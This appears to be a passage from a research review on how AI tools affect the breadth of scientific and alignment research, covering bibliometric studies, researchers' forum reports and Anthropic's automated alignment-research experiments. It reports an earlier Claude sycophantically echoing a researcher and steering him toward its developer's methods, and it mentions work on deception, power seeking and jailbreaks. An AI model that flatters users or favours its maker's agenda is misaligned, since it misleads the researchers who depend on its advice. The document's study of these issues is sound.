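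Different tools also find different sources. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) describes an audit by Grossman and colleagues of 11,500 queries to Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews and Gemini. The average overlap between their sources was below 0.2, where 1 means identical lists. At 0.2, two lists of ten sources would share about three. This is mildly reassuring about homogenization, since researchers who use different tools will often see different pages. However, all three of these audits cover the general web, where most sites are not research.

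*Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) audited an academic tool using ten queries. The tool returned 262 references from 105 sources, but 29% of the references came from just three sources. About 21% of the references had more than 100 citations, and about 11% had none. This is far from the pattern that Algaba and colleagues found, though ten queries are too few to generalize from.

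Research agents have largely stopped inventing references, which was one of GPT-4o's problems. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) ran seven agents on a narrow biomedical question, and five of them, including GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented none. But even the best agent missed about half of the papers that experts had chosen.

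Access to papers also limits what an agent finds. In the test with 102 articles, the quality of the results depended mainly on access. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) says that AI-written reviews rely on papers available online and tend to omit books, chapters and older literature. Kusumegi and colleagues found a rise in books, which fits poorly with this, but the two findings may concern different books, since the Bing comparison counted only those on arXiv. Access is a particular obstacle between fields because many engineering journals charge for it, and an agent may then have to rely on an abstract that leaves out a theorem's conditions.

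These audits count websites, journals and citations, not disciplines. The closest thing to a count of disciplines still comes from the Idea-Catalyst tests, where the free-form baseline mostly stayed within computer science.

The usual ways of improving academic search may make it harder to find work from distant fields. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that reads a whole paper, searches for related work and then follows the bibliographies of what it finds. This raised the share of a paper's real references that the search found from below 20% to above 80%. But following bibliographies leads only to papers that earlier authors cited, so if alignment papers rarely cite control theory, the agent will rarely find it.

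In the same study, a language model judged how relevant each reference was. It rated 51% of people's references as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% of those that the best AI systems ranked highly. Some of the people's weaker references were probably favours to colleagues, since people were 2.5 times as likely as the best systems to cite a direct collaborator. But if the model judged relevance by topic, it may also have underrated papers from other fields that supplied a useful theorem, such as a paper on aircraft stability cited in a paper on language models.

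## Whether scientists moved into more distant fields after 2022

Researchers can cite more varied work without changing what they work on. Kusumegi and colleagues left open whether people who use language models cross disciplinary boundaries. Publication records partly answer this, because they show which fields a person's own papers belong to each year.

### More fields per author

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tracks the publication histories of 775,323 scientists. Most work in biomedicine. Medicine is the main field for 56% and computer science for only 1%. The database OpenAlex assigns each paper to one of 26 fields. Zheng and colleagues counted the fields each scientist published in each year, then extended the 2011–2022 trend in a straight line to 2025. The last column is calculated from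 the gaps they report between the actual figures and that line.

| Measure | 2022 | 2025 | 2025 on the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields per author | 2.3 | 2.8 | about 2.4 |
| Authors who published in a field new to them | 30.4% | 35.5% | about 28.8% |
| Rao–Stirling index | 0.176 | 0.199 | about 0.176 |

In 2025, the number of fields was 15.6% above the trend, and the share of authors entering a new field was 23.2% above. The rise remained when Zheng and colleagues compared the same authors over time and controlled for how many papers they wrote, which matters because people who write more papers in a year usually cover more fields.

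Counting fields treats a move from medicine to nursing like a move from medicine to engineering. The Rao–Stirling index, a common measure of interdisciplinarity, takes distance into account:

$$RS = \sum_c \sum_k p_c\, p_k\, d(c,k).$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of an author's papers in field $c$, and $d(c,k)$ is the distance between fields $c$ and $k$, which is zero when they are the same field. Two fields are close if the same papers tend to cite both. Suppose 100 papers cite medicine, 100 cite engineering and 20 of these cite both. The distance is then $1 - 20/\sqrt{100 \times 100} = 0.8$. If 60 papers cited both, it would be 0.4.

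For an author with two fields, the formula reduces to $2p(1-p)d$. A doctor with 80% of her papers in medicine and 20% in a field 0.4 away scores $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.128$. If the second field is 0.8 away, she scores 0.256. If she stays with the nearer field but splits her papers evenly, she scores 0.2. So the index rises when an author moves into a more distant field or when she divides her work more evenly between fields she already worked in.

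The average rose modestly, from 0.176 to 0.199. For an author with two fields 0.6 apart, this would mean raising the second field's share of her papers from about 18% to about 21%.

References moved less than papers did. In 2025, 37.4% of the works an average author cited came from outside the citing paper's field, 6.1% above the trend. Zheng and colleagues also measured each paper's "pivot", the distance between the fields it cites and the fields the same author cited in the previous three years. The average pivot fell from 0.236 in 2011 to 0.226 in 2022, then rose to 0.242 by 2025.

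Most of that growth came from experienced scientists, whose average pivot rose from 0.223 to 0.256, while junior authors' pivots stayed roughly flat. This weakens the case that language models caused the change, because younger scientists' papers show more signs of AI writing. Zheng and colleagues suggest that junior scientists have to build a recognizable specialty to win jobs and grants, whereas established ones have the freedom and contacts to act on a new idea. If they are right, a doctoral student may learn about a distant field from a language model and still be unable to risk working in it.

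Authors from low- and middle-income countries where English isn't widely used had the largest pivots and the clearest increase, from 0.270 to 0.315. Chinese authors probably account for most of the increase. Cheaper translation and easier searching could explain this pattern, but so could a change in Chinese research funding.

### Other reasons for the rise

The way Zheng and colleagues chose their sample may have produced part of the rise. They kept only authors with at least three papers from 2023–2025 in PubMed Central, an archive of mostly biomedical papers, and at least three papers of any kind before 2022. Suppose two engineers each spend three years on medical research and publish three papers in the archive, one in 2016–2018 and the other in 2023–2025. Only the second qualifies, and her move appears in the data as a post-2022 entry into a new field. The sample therefore leaves out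 engineers who moved into biomedicine earlier and then returned to engineering, and comparing each author's later papers with their own earlier ones doesn't remove this bias.

The bias may explain part of the increase, which was largest among authors in the physical sciences and engineering. The combinations that grew most were also between biomedical fields and technical ones, especially engineering. But the pattern also appeared in the other broad domains, so the bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

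The end of the pandemic may have contributed too. Many biomedical researchers worked on COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022, and their return to other subjects would look like a pivot. Some researchers may also have begun to study AI itself. A doctor who tests a chatbot on medical exam questions could count as entering computer science, even though she didn't need an assistant to discover the field.

After 2022, authors who shared a main field spread their papers outside it more evenly across other fields, so they weren't all moving into the same fashionable one. This is encouraging whatever its cause, because links between fields need this kind of variety to counter homogenization.

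### Authors who were already broader

To connect these changes with language models, Zheng and colleagues estimated how much of each paper resembled machine-written text. Like the Kusumegi study, they relied on words that models use more often than people do. The average share of AI-like sentences rose from 5% in 2021 to 19% in 2025. Zheng and colleagues then compared 244,062 authors whose recent papers averaged at least 15% AI-like sentences with 211,911 authors whose papers averaged at most 5%, matching the two groups by main field, career stage, type of country and recent output.

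The high-AI authors published in more fields and entered new ones more often, but they had already done so before 2023, when hardly anyone was using these tools. People who like to explore new fields may also like to try new software, which would produce the difference even if the software had no effect on their research.

The gap widened after 2022, and language models might explain this increase. As in the Bing comparison, the increase measures their effect only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace. Scientists who already explored more may well have kept speeding up without them. The scientists also chose whether to use a model, so the groups probably differ in other ways.

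Another difficulty is that Zheng and colleagues took the detector's word frequencies from biology preprints and applied them to papers from many fields. If ordinary engineering prose uses more of the words that count as AI-like, a biologist who starts publishing in engineering will seem to have started using a language model even if she hasn't. Matching authors by their main field wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from papers they publish outside it.

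Zheng and colleagues interpret their results as selection plus reinforcement: scientists who were already exploring took up the tools, and the tools may have helped them explore further. They don't claim to have shown causation. The association is also weak. The correlation between an author's AI-writing rate and Rao–Stirling index is 0.237, so one accounts for less than 6% of the variation in the other.

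### Whether a model replaces the colleague who would catch mistakes

Scientists have usually entered an unfamiliar field by working with someone in it. After 2022, with language models available, scientists in general collaborated across fields more than before. The average author's collaborators came from 5.2 fields in 2025, compared with the 4.4 expected from the earlier trend, and the share of papers with at least one co-author from another field rose from 70.1% in 2022 to 76.0%.

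Authors whose collaborators come from varied fields tend to write papers in varied fields themselves. This link is weaker among authors with strong signs of AI writing, and it weakened further for them after 2022. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that some of these authors now combine fields with less help from specialists.

A co-author from the source field contributes the idea and objects when someone misuses it. An assistant that is good at supplying ideas may make her seem unnecessary before anyone has checked whether it can also catch misuse. In the earlier example of Lyapunov's method, a control engineer would have caught the missing condition. If the alignment researcher writes the paper with only an assistant, the next person likely to notice the error is a reviewer, who may also come from alignment.

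But the weaker link doesn't show that this is happening. Zheng and colleagues assign each collaborator to a single main field, so a biologist who also knows a lot of statistics counts only as a biologist. They also found that authors who work in several fields increasingly collaborated with others who do the same. As such teams become more common, the measure misses more of what collaborators know, which would weaken the link between a team's fields and its paper's fields even if every borrowed idea still came from a person.

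Statements of who did what in a paper are slightly more informative. In 137,120 papers with standardized statements, authors reported an average of 4.78 roles each in 2022 and 4.56 in 2025, mostly because co-authors shared fewer roles. When two people analyse the same data, each can catch the other's errors, so less sharing may mean less mutual checking. But the share of papers that reported "validation" as a role rose from 54.1% in 2020–2022 to 55.2% in 2023–2025, and papers with more AI-like text were more likely to report it. Someone may be checking the AI's work, though we can't tell from the label who checked what or how well.

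None of these figures measures how often papers make mistakes. Researchers could test this directly by asking specialists to review a sample of papers that borrow from their field, some with a co-author from that field and some without, and judge how often the borrowed method's assumptions fail.

### How authors can roam while the field stays the same

Bekkerman and colleagues found little sign that science as a whole covered more ground after 2022, even if individual scientists spread out. Most of the trends they examined in 2.5 million papers across five disciplines continued. The exceptions include reference lists, which in health sciences had been growing by about 0.9 entries a year and then grew by 2.6.

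They compared random pairs of papers using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for two papers that use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 for two papers with no terms in common. If a share $s$ of the terms matches exactly and the rest don't overlap, the distance is $\sqrt{1-s}$, so two papers that match on half of their terms are about 0.71 apart.

Two randomly chosen papers are usually about 0.98 apart, which makes changes in distance look smaller than they are. In computer science, the average distance fell by 0.016 over the decade. From a starting point of 0.98, that would raise the matching share in the simple case from about 4% to about 7%, which is a meaningful narrowing. The fall slowed, however, from 0.0019 a year up to 2022 to 0.0011 a year afterwards. Over the decade, "deep learning" rose from the 152nd most common term in computer science to the 31st, and "language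 model" rose from the 970th to the 28th. Language models may well have narrowed computer science by becoming a popular research topic, rather than by giving everyone the same advice.

Authors can roam more without changing the range of a whole discipline, because they may simply trade places. Imagine ten doctors and ten engineers who all write the same number of papers. At first, each puts 90% of their work into their own field and 10% into the other. Later, the split is 70% to 30%. With a distance of 0.8 between the fields, the Rao–Stirling index changes as follows:

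| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average author | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| All papers pooled | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The average author's index more than doubles, but half of all papers are still medical and half are still about engineering, so two papers picked at random are as likely to differ in field as before. Because individuals now work more broadly while the overall mix is unchanged, the doctors and the engineers have become more alike, and a paper's field is a less reliable clue to who wrote it. That could be healthy, if people in both fields now understand one another, or it could be the "monoculture of the knower" that Messeri and Crockett fear, but the totals don't show which.

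The example also assumes that the doctors' engineering papers resemble the engineers' own. If the doctors instead combined the fields in ways neither group had tried, new topics would appear and the pool might grow more varied, though some of their papers would share terms with both fields.

The two studies don't fully agree. Zheng and colleagues found that papers in the major fields were spread more evenly over some 3,700 topics after 2022, whereas the Bekkerman measure stayed flat or fell in biomedicine. Both findings can be true, because a shift from crowded topics to related ones with fewer papers makes the spread more even without changing the vocabulary much. The studies also cover different papers, since one follows a fixed group of authors and the other includes papers by anyone.

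The Bekkerman result is least certain in biomedicine, where most of the scientists in the Zheng study's sample work. In health sciences, the evidence favoured a faster narrowing after 2022 by about 7 to 1, but this support disappeared when the researchers left out 2025. In life sciences, the data were inconclusive. With only three years of data after 2022, a small change in either direction could still look like a flat line in these disciplines.

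### Papers that use AI as a research method

The 4.63% narrowing mentioned at the start of the report comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which later appeared in Nature. They trained a classifier to find papers that use AI in six natural sciences and excluded computer science and mathematics. The classifier found 310,957 among the 41.3 million papers (0.75%).

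To compare the range of papers that used AI with the range of those that didn't, the researchers turned each paper into an embedding, drew 1,000 random papers from each group and measured how far the most distant paper lay from the group's centre. They repeated this 1,000 times in each discipline. The papers that used AI typically covered a 4.63% narrower range. This figure doesn't track how science changed after people adopted AI. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, so papers that all use X-ray crystallography, for example, might well cover a narrower range than the rest of chemistry too.

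Hao and colleagues also looked at whether papers that cite the same work cite one another. If ten papers cite a work, there are 45 possible links among them, and if nine of those links exist, the share is 20%. For work that used AI, the share was 22% lower, which in this example would leave about seven links. The researchers call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many people work near the same popular result without building on each other's work. The most likely reason they found for the concentration is that AI methods need data, so researchers who use them work in areas where data are plentiful.

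That explanation fits a neural network trained on protein structures much better than a chat assistant, which can discuss fields with hardly any data. Most of the AI in this study is older than chat assistants. Hao and colleagues divide their period into conventional machine learning (1980–2014), deep learning (2015–2022) and generative AI (from 2023), and their data end in 2025. The most common methods over the whole period include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old. Language models are also among the frequent methods, but Hao and colleagues call their analysis of the latest era preliminary.

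The classifier uses only titles and abstracts, so a chemist who asks ChatGPT which other fields have studied her problem is counted as not using AI if her abstract doesn't mention it. The study is therefore good evidence only that a powerful method can draw researchers toward the same data-rich problems. It would be more relevant to alignment if alignment researchers used models mainly to run experiments on failures that already have benchmarks, because those failures would then attract attention as data-rich topics do in other fields.

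### Grant proposals that resemble funded work

Published papers reflect ideas that people had a year or more earlier. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied research at an earlier stage, using about 5,700 confidential grant proposals from two large American universities, including rejected ones. The proposals went to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other sciences. The study also used the public summaries of about 131,000 grants that the two agencies awarded.

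They estimated AI involvement from word frequencies and measured how distinctive each proposal was by its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. Unlike most research on this question, their main comparison is between proposals by the same investigator, so an investigator's lasting tendency to explore or play safe can't explain the result. An investigator's proposals ranked lower in distinctiveness when AI involvement was high than when it was low, by about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and 4 for NIH awards.

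To test whether AI-polished prose makes proposals look alike, Qian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 6,000 grant summaries from 2021. The rewritten summaries were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals, which suggests that the measure reflects subject matter more than style.

But a proposal can be less distinctive without being less interdisciplinary. Suppose an agency divides its grants equally between two unrelated fields, so that the distance between them is 1. A proposal that belongs entirely to one field is at distance 0 from half of the grants and 1 from the other half, an average of 0.5. A proposal whose embedding lies halfway between the fields is only 0.29 from each, so it counts as less distinctive even though it joins the two fields. The drop of 4 or 5 points could therefore reflect safer ideas, or it could partly reflect an increase in proposals that combine fields the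 agency already funds.

In a second test, Qian and colleagues measured how far each proposal lay from the same investigator's recent proposals. If models were leading investigators into new fields, this distance should be greater for proposals with more AI involvement, but they found no significant difference at either agency. This counts against the optimistic reading, although the test covered only the two universities' proposals and could have missed a small effect.

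The result doesn't contradict the rise in the Zheng study. Scientists may have entered new fields after 2022 for reasons unrelated to language models, or they may explore new fields in their papers but propose familiar work to funders. NIH proposals with high AI involvement were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding than those with low involvement, while NSF proposals showed no significant difference. If NIH reviewers favour proposals that resemble earlier grants, applicants have a reason to use an AI assistant to make their proposals more like those grants. Qian and colleagues did not test that explanation.

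Their design also cannot rule out that investigators save AI for their more routine proposals. An applicant may prefer to write up an unusual idea herself and let a model draft the renewal of an old project. The loss of distinctiveness was also no longer significant when they rebuilt the detector around one of Google's Gemini models, though detectors based on Claude and Llama gave results broadly similar to the original. They argue that GPT-3.5 is the best reference because most applicants were using ChatGPT at the time.

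The table compares the four studies. None of them recorded what anyone asked a model.

| Study | What it measured | On whom or what | Whether it can show cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Number and distance of the fields that authors publish in, and their collaborators' fields | 775,323 mainly biomedical scientists, 2011–2025 | No. Authors with signs of AI use were already broader, and the sample favours recent arrivals in biomedicine |
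| Bekkerman and colleagues | Difference in words and terms between random papers | 2.5 million papers in five disciplines, 2015–2025 | No. It can detect a change in a trend, but not the reason, and has three years of data after 2022 |
| Hao and colleagues | Ground covered by papers that use AI methods, compared with other papers | 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, 1980–2025 | No. The two groups differ in more than their use of AI, and most of the period predates chat assistants |
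| Qian and colleagues | Distance of proposals from recently funded grants and from the investigator's own earlier proposals | About 5,700 proposals from two universities and 131,000 awards, 2021–2025 | No. Comparing investigators with themselves removes lasting differences between people, but not their choice of when to use AI |

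## What alignment researchers report about their own use

The closest evidence of what alignment researchers ask models and what they do with the answers is what they write about their own work, since publication records don't show either. In a 2026 LessWrong thread, someone asked how people were using current AI systems for agent foundations and other theoretical work on AI safety. A researcher who works with David Lorell answered that Lorell tries to hand something to a language model about once a day. The researcher said the models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts relevant to the problem. Occasionally they combined a few such facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel, the researcher said, they were "almost always useless", because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense.

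This answer probably dates from around March 2026, since another reply calls a review from December 2025 three months out of date. Someone later asked whether Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol were any better, saying they had noticed no significant difference themselves but had become lazy about testing. The researcher replied that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had dramatically sped up their programming even before Fable, but that the models were otherwise still mostly a better search engine. Another person, apparently Lorell, was still testing both models and said only that they had improved at things earlier models already did fairly well.

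Finding a known fact can be a real help to a theorist. Suppose she has two probability distributions, $P$ and $Q$, for what a system will do next. She has proved that their Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most 0.02. She wants to know how far they can disagree about the probability of any event $A$. If she doesn't know Pinsker's inequality from information theory, a model can supply it:

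$$|P(A) - Q(A)| \le \sqrt{D/2}.$$

The probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event can therefore differ by at most 0.1. Applying the inequality here takes almost no work, because it holds for any two distributions. But if she wants to say when a system that has learned new concepts still has the same goal as before, she has to do the novel work of deciding which distributions to compare before any inequality can help.

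The report from Lorell's colleague supports the claim that models help with exposure and counts against the claim that they can do the harder kind of transfer. It is only weak evidence about links between fields, because the colleague didn't mention where the facts came from. Pinsker's inequality would be a link to information theory, but a lemma from an older agent foundations paper would not be a link to an outside field. Much of this work is also mathematical, and GPT-5 did best at literature search in mathematics.

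### An assistant with a favourite school

Two years earlier, Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, described worse results in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024). He had mostly used versions of Claude from before Claude 3, and compared their help with programming to their help with mathematical philosophy. The two tasks seemed similar to him because both involve turning a description in ordinary language into a formal specification. He could fix a model's bad code by pointing out problems until it worked, but he described the answers he got about technical alignment as "garbage".

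Demski complained that Claude enthusiastically agreed with whatever he wrote and summarized his own points back to him. An assistant like this is risky for anyone borrowing from an unfamiliar field. If the researcher in the Lyapunov example overlooked one of the method's conditions, an agreeable assistant would tell her she had understood the method instead of pointing out the mistake.

The way Demski used the models may explain part of his disappointment. He told a commenter that he usually prompted them with many pages of conversation about a topic that interested him, and that he skimmed or ignored the replies because they were bad. The commenter had also never succeeded with long conversations, but found models useful when asking one question and rephrasing it several times. Demski also noted that Claude 3 seemed somewhat better and that models help beginners more than experts, which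 might be another explanation if he was a better safety researcher than programmer.

Demski reports that whenever he discussed an alignment problem with Claude, it tried to bring in Constitutional AI as the solution, sometimes with incoherent arguments. Constitutional AI is a method from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for training a model on feedback that another model gives according to written principles. In one conversation, which he could no longer find, Claude argued passionately for understanding a neural network "weight by weight" instead of taking a more theoretical approach. More generally, he found it enthusiastic and defensive about the empirical kind of safety work that Anthropic does.

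Demski believed that Anthropic had only meant to teach Claude some facts about itself, and that the enthusiasm was a side effect. Perhaps Claude had generalized from how people tend to defend their own background, or from how people who explain an idea in depth usually like it. A commenter thought the training method taught Claude to love its principles, which could also have happened without anyone intending it.

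An assistant biased toward one school of alignment research would steer many people toward it, whereas a human mentor with the same bias reaches only a few students. Suppose 100 newcomers would otherwise divide evenly among five schools. If 30 of them follow the assistant's advice and it recommends one school 60% of the time, that school gets 18 of the 30 and 14 of the other 70, for a total of 32 instead of 20. The newcomers would have trouble noticing the bias because they don't yet know what else the assistant could have recommended.

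The same habit could keep researchers from making links to outside fields. For example, a researcher who asks about a model that drifts after release might hear about Constitutional AI instead of control theory.

Demski's report concerns models that Anthropic replaced long ago, so it can't show whether current ones favour a particular school of alignment research. Researchers could test this by giving models from several developers the same alignment problems, each with a few approaches that experts consider equally promising, and counting the recommendations. If Claude recommended Anthropic's methods more often than other companies' models did, that would suggest a preference for its developer's school. If all the models favoured the same school, the preference might come from the literature.

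These accounts come from a handful of people who chose to write on one forum. Most are specialists, who already know much of what a search of their own field would return. None describes coming to alignment from economics or control theory with a model's help, the experience most relevant to the debate about bridges. This self-selection could make models look either more or less useful than they are. People who find models useless may stop testing them, as one person in the 2026 thread nearly had, while people who found a good idea may be saving it for a paper.

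### A chatbot that searches alignment's own literature

Demski wanted safety researchers to work with engineers on better tools. He imagined a model that would serve the AI safety community as a kind of wiki, like a more sophisticated version of Stampy, a bot that answers questions about AI safety. He also wanted assistants to ask questions before giving advice. This would especially help with finding relevant work in outside fields, because an assistant can't identify which field has studied a problem without information about the problem's structure.

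AISafety.info, a site run by specialists and volunteers, has a chatbot called Stampy that uses retrieval-augmented generation. The slides for *Alignment Chatbot* (2023) describe how the developers split a collection of documents into short chunks and compute an embedding for each. When a user asks a question, the program looks for the most relevant chunks. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains that a language model then summarizes these chunks, and the site shows the summary with links to the sources. Readers can use the links to check the summary, since the model sometimes makes things up.

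StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset* includes course readings on AI safety, research papers from arXiv, and blogs from DeepMind's safety researchers, AI Impacts and others. According to a commenter on Demski's essay, it also includes material from Arbital, a site with many articles on alignment theory, and relevant posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. Posts need a minimum karma, a score based on readers' votes, to be included.

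This makes the chatbot well suited to connecting communities within alignment. For example, a machine-learning researcher who asks why an AI system might resist shutdown could get both a theoretical argument from Arbital and an experimental paper, even if she never reads forums.

The chatbot is much less suited to reaching outside fields, because it can return only what is in the collection. Suppose a question about drift has a similarity of 0.80 to a forum post on changing goals and 0.74 to a paper on shifting data. A chapter on Lyapunov's method might have scored 0.85, but if nobody added it, the chatbot will summarize the post and the paper. The language model may know Lyapunov's method from its training, but it is prompted to summarize the retrieved chunks. The karma rule also favours ideas that forum readers already like. Outside ideas can still appear if an alignment researcher has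 already written about them, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did about incomplete contracts.

One of the developers wrote in 2024 that they expected the chatbot would at first help people find existing knowledge, and that they could write another prompt for brainstorming. But a new prompt wouldn't change which texts the chatbot searches. To cover control theory or economics, the developers would have to add textbooks and papers from those fields, and the search would have to match those texts to questions phrased in alignment's vocabulary.

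### Agents that can test their proposals

The theorists on LessWrong had to judge every suggestion by reading it. Anthropic has also run experiments on alignment problems where a program can score a proposal within hours, and it announced one of them in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The full write-up, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes giving nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

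The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

The ceiling is the strong student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. For example, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75 if its teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

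One of the agents' methods shows what borrowing looks like in such work. The task is to decide which of two chat answers people prefer, and the teacher chooses answer A. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student model gives A only a 30% chance of being better. The method also estimates the teacher's reliability on similar examples. If the teacher chooses A 80% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better, Bayes' rule gives

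$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.4} \approx 0.46.$$

The student then trains on a 46% chance for A instead of the teacher's label. If the teacher chose A equally often in both cases, its choice would carry no information and the figure would stay at 30%. After training, the method uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability and repeats the process. The method scored 0.78.

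Statisticians published the general technique, expectation–maximization, in the 1970s, so in a sense the idea came from another field. But machine learning adopted it long ago, and the agents could have found it without looking outside their own field. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. They think the model's own preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences might have helped. Of the four steps, transfer was the one that failed, because the new setting lacked something the method needed.

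In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported the results mentioned earlier, in which agents found better ways than people did to reduce alignment failures in small models. (They later retitled the study to limit the claim to "well-characterized" failures.)

Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five other agents then worked on each failure in parallel, sharing a forum and leaderboard. Each wrote a short paper describing its method before training began, so it couldn't invent a justification after seeing the result.

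Anthropic's summary makes the agents' lead over human researchers look larger than it was. On deception, the summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers closed 20%. But the agents' figure averages the best results of several runs, while the human figure averages all the proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The two methods also shared a core idea, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it.

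Chen and colleagues didn't sort the 1,601 methods by field of origin, so one could have come from an outside field, though nothing in their breakdown suggests it. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, was the main technique in 56% of the methods, and learning from preferences between answers was the main one in 28%. Both are standard in machine learning. The two best proposals on deception, one by the agents and one by the people, also cite only work on machine learning.

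For each failure, the agents mostly used the approach that dominated the literature. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preferences. This is some evidence on whether current models favour a school of thought. The agents didn't push one method for everything, whereas Demski said Claude did so with Constitutional AI. On two failures they switched methods when another worked better, but they rarely went far beyond the published work on each problem.

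The survey's scope probably encouraged this. It covered general safety training methods, methods for the particular failure, its causes and measurement, and recent adjacent work. Nobody told the agents to check what psychologists know about lying or what economists know about incentives.

Giving the agents a more varied start didn't help for long. In one test on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests, Chen and colleagues gave five agents a different human idea each. They classified the resulting methods into eight families and measured diversity by entropy:

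$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of methods in family $i$. If the agents used all eight families equally, $H$ would be 3. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea. In the second half of the runs, both were near 0.4, which is what one would get if 92% of methods were in one family and 8% in another. The varied teams also scored no higher. In the April study, by contrast, different starting directions did keep the agents' ideas varied and led to better scores.

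A novelty rule had more effect. In two further runs, an agent could train a method only if another model judged it surprising enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas averaged 36 and 41. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse. This fits the Idea-Catalyst result that models look for more distant ideas when a rule requires it. A similar rule could require the agents to borrow from a named outside field, and the benchmarks would show whether that helped.

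Outside ideas did enter the study through its benchmarks. One test of social bias draws on a 2004 field experiment in which economists sent employers fictitious résumés under names that suggested different races. Several privacy tests rely on contextual integrity, a theory from philosophy and law. Under this theory, whether sharing information is acceptable depends on the norms of the setting it came from, so a doctor may pass a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. People had already adapted these ideas into benchmarks that a program could score, a step that Lorell's colleague found models couldn't do.

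Much alignment research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that it includes many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated research on these tasks could look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. Borrowing a theory without one of its conditions could easily cause such an error, and no score would reveal it.
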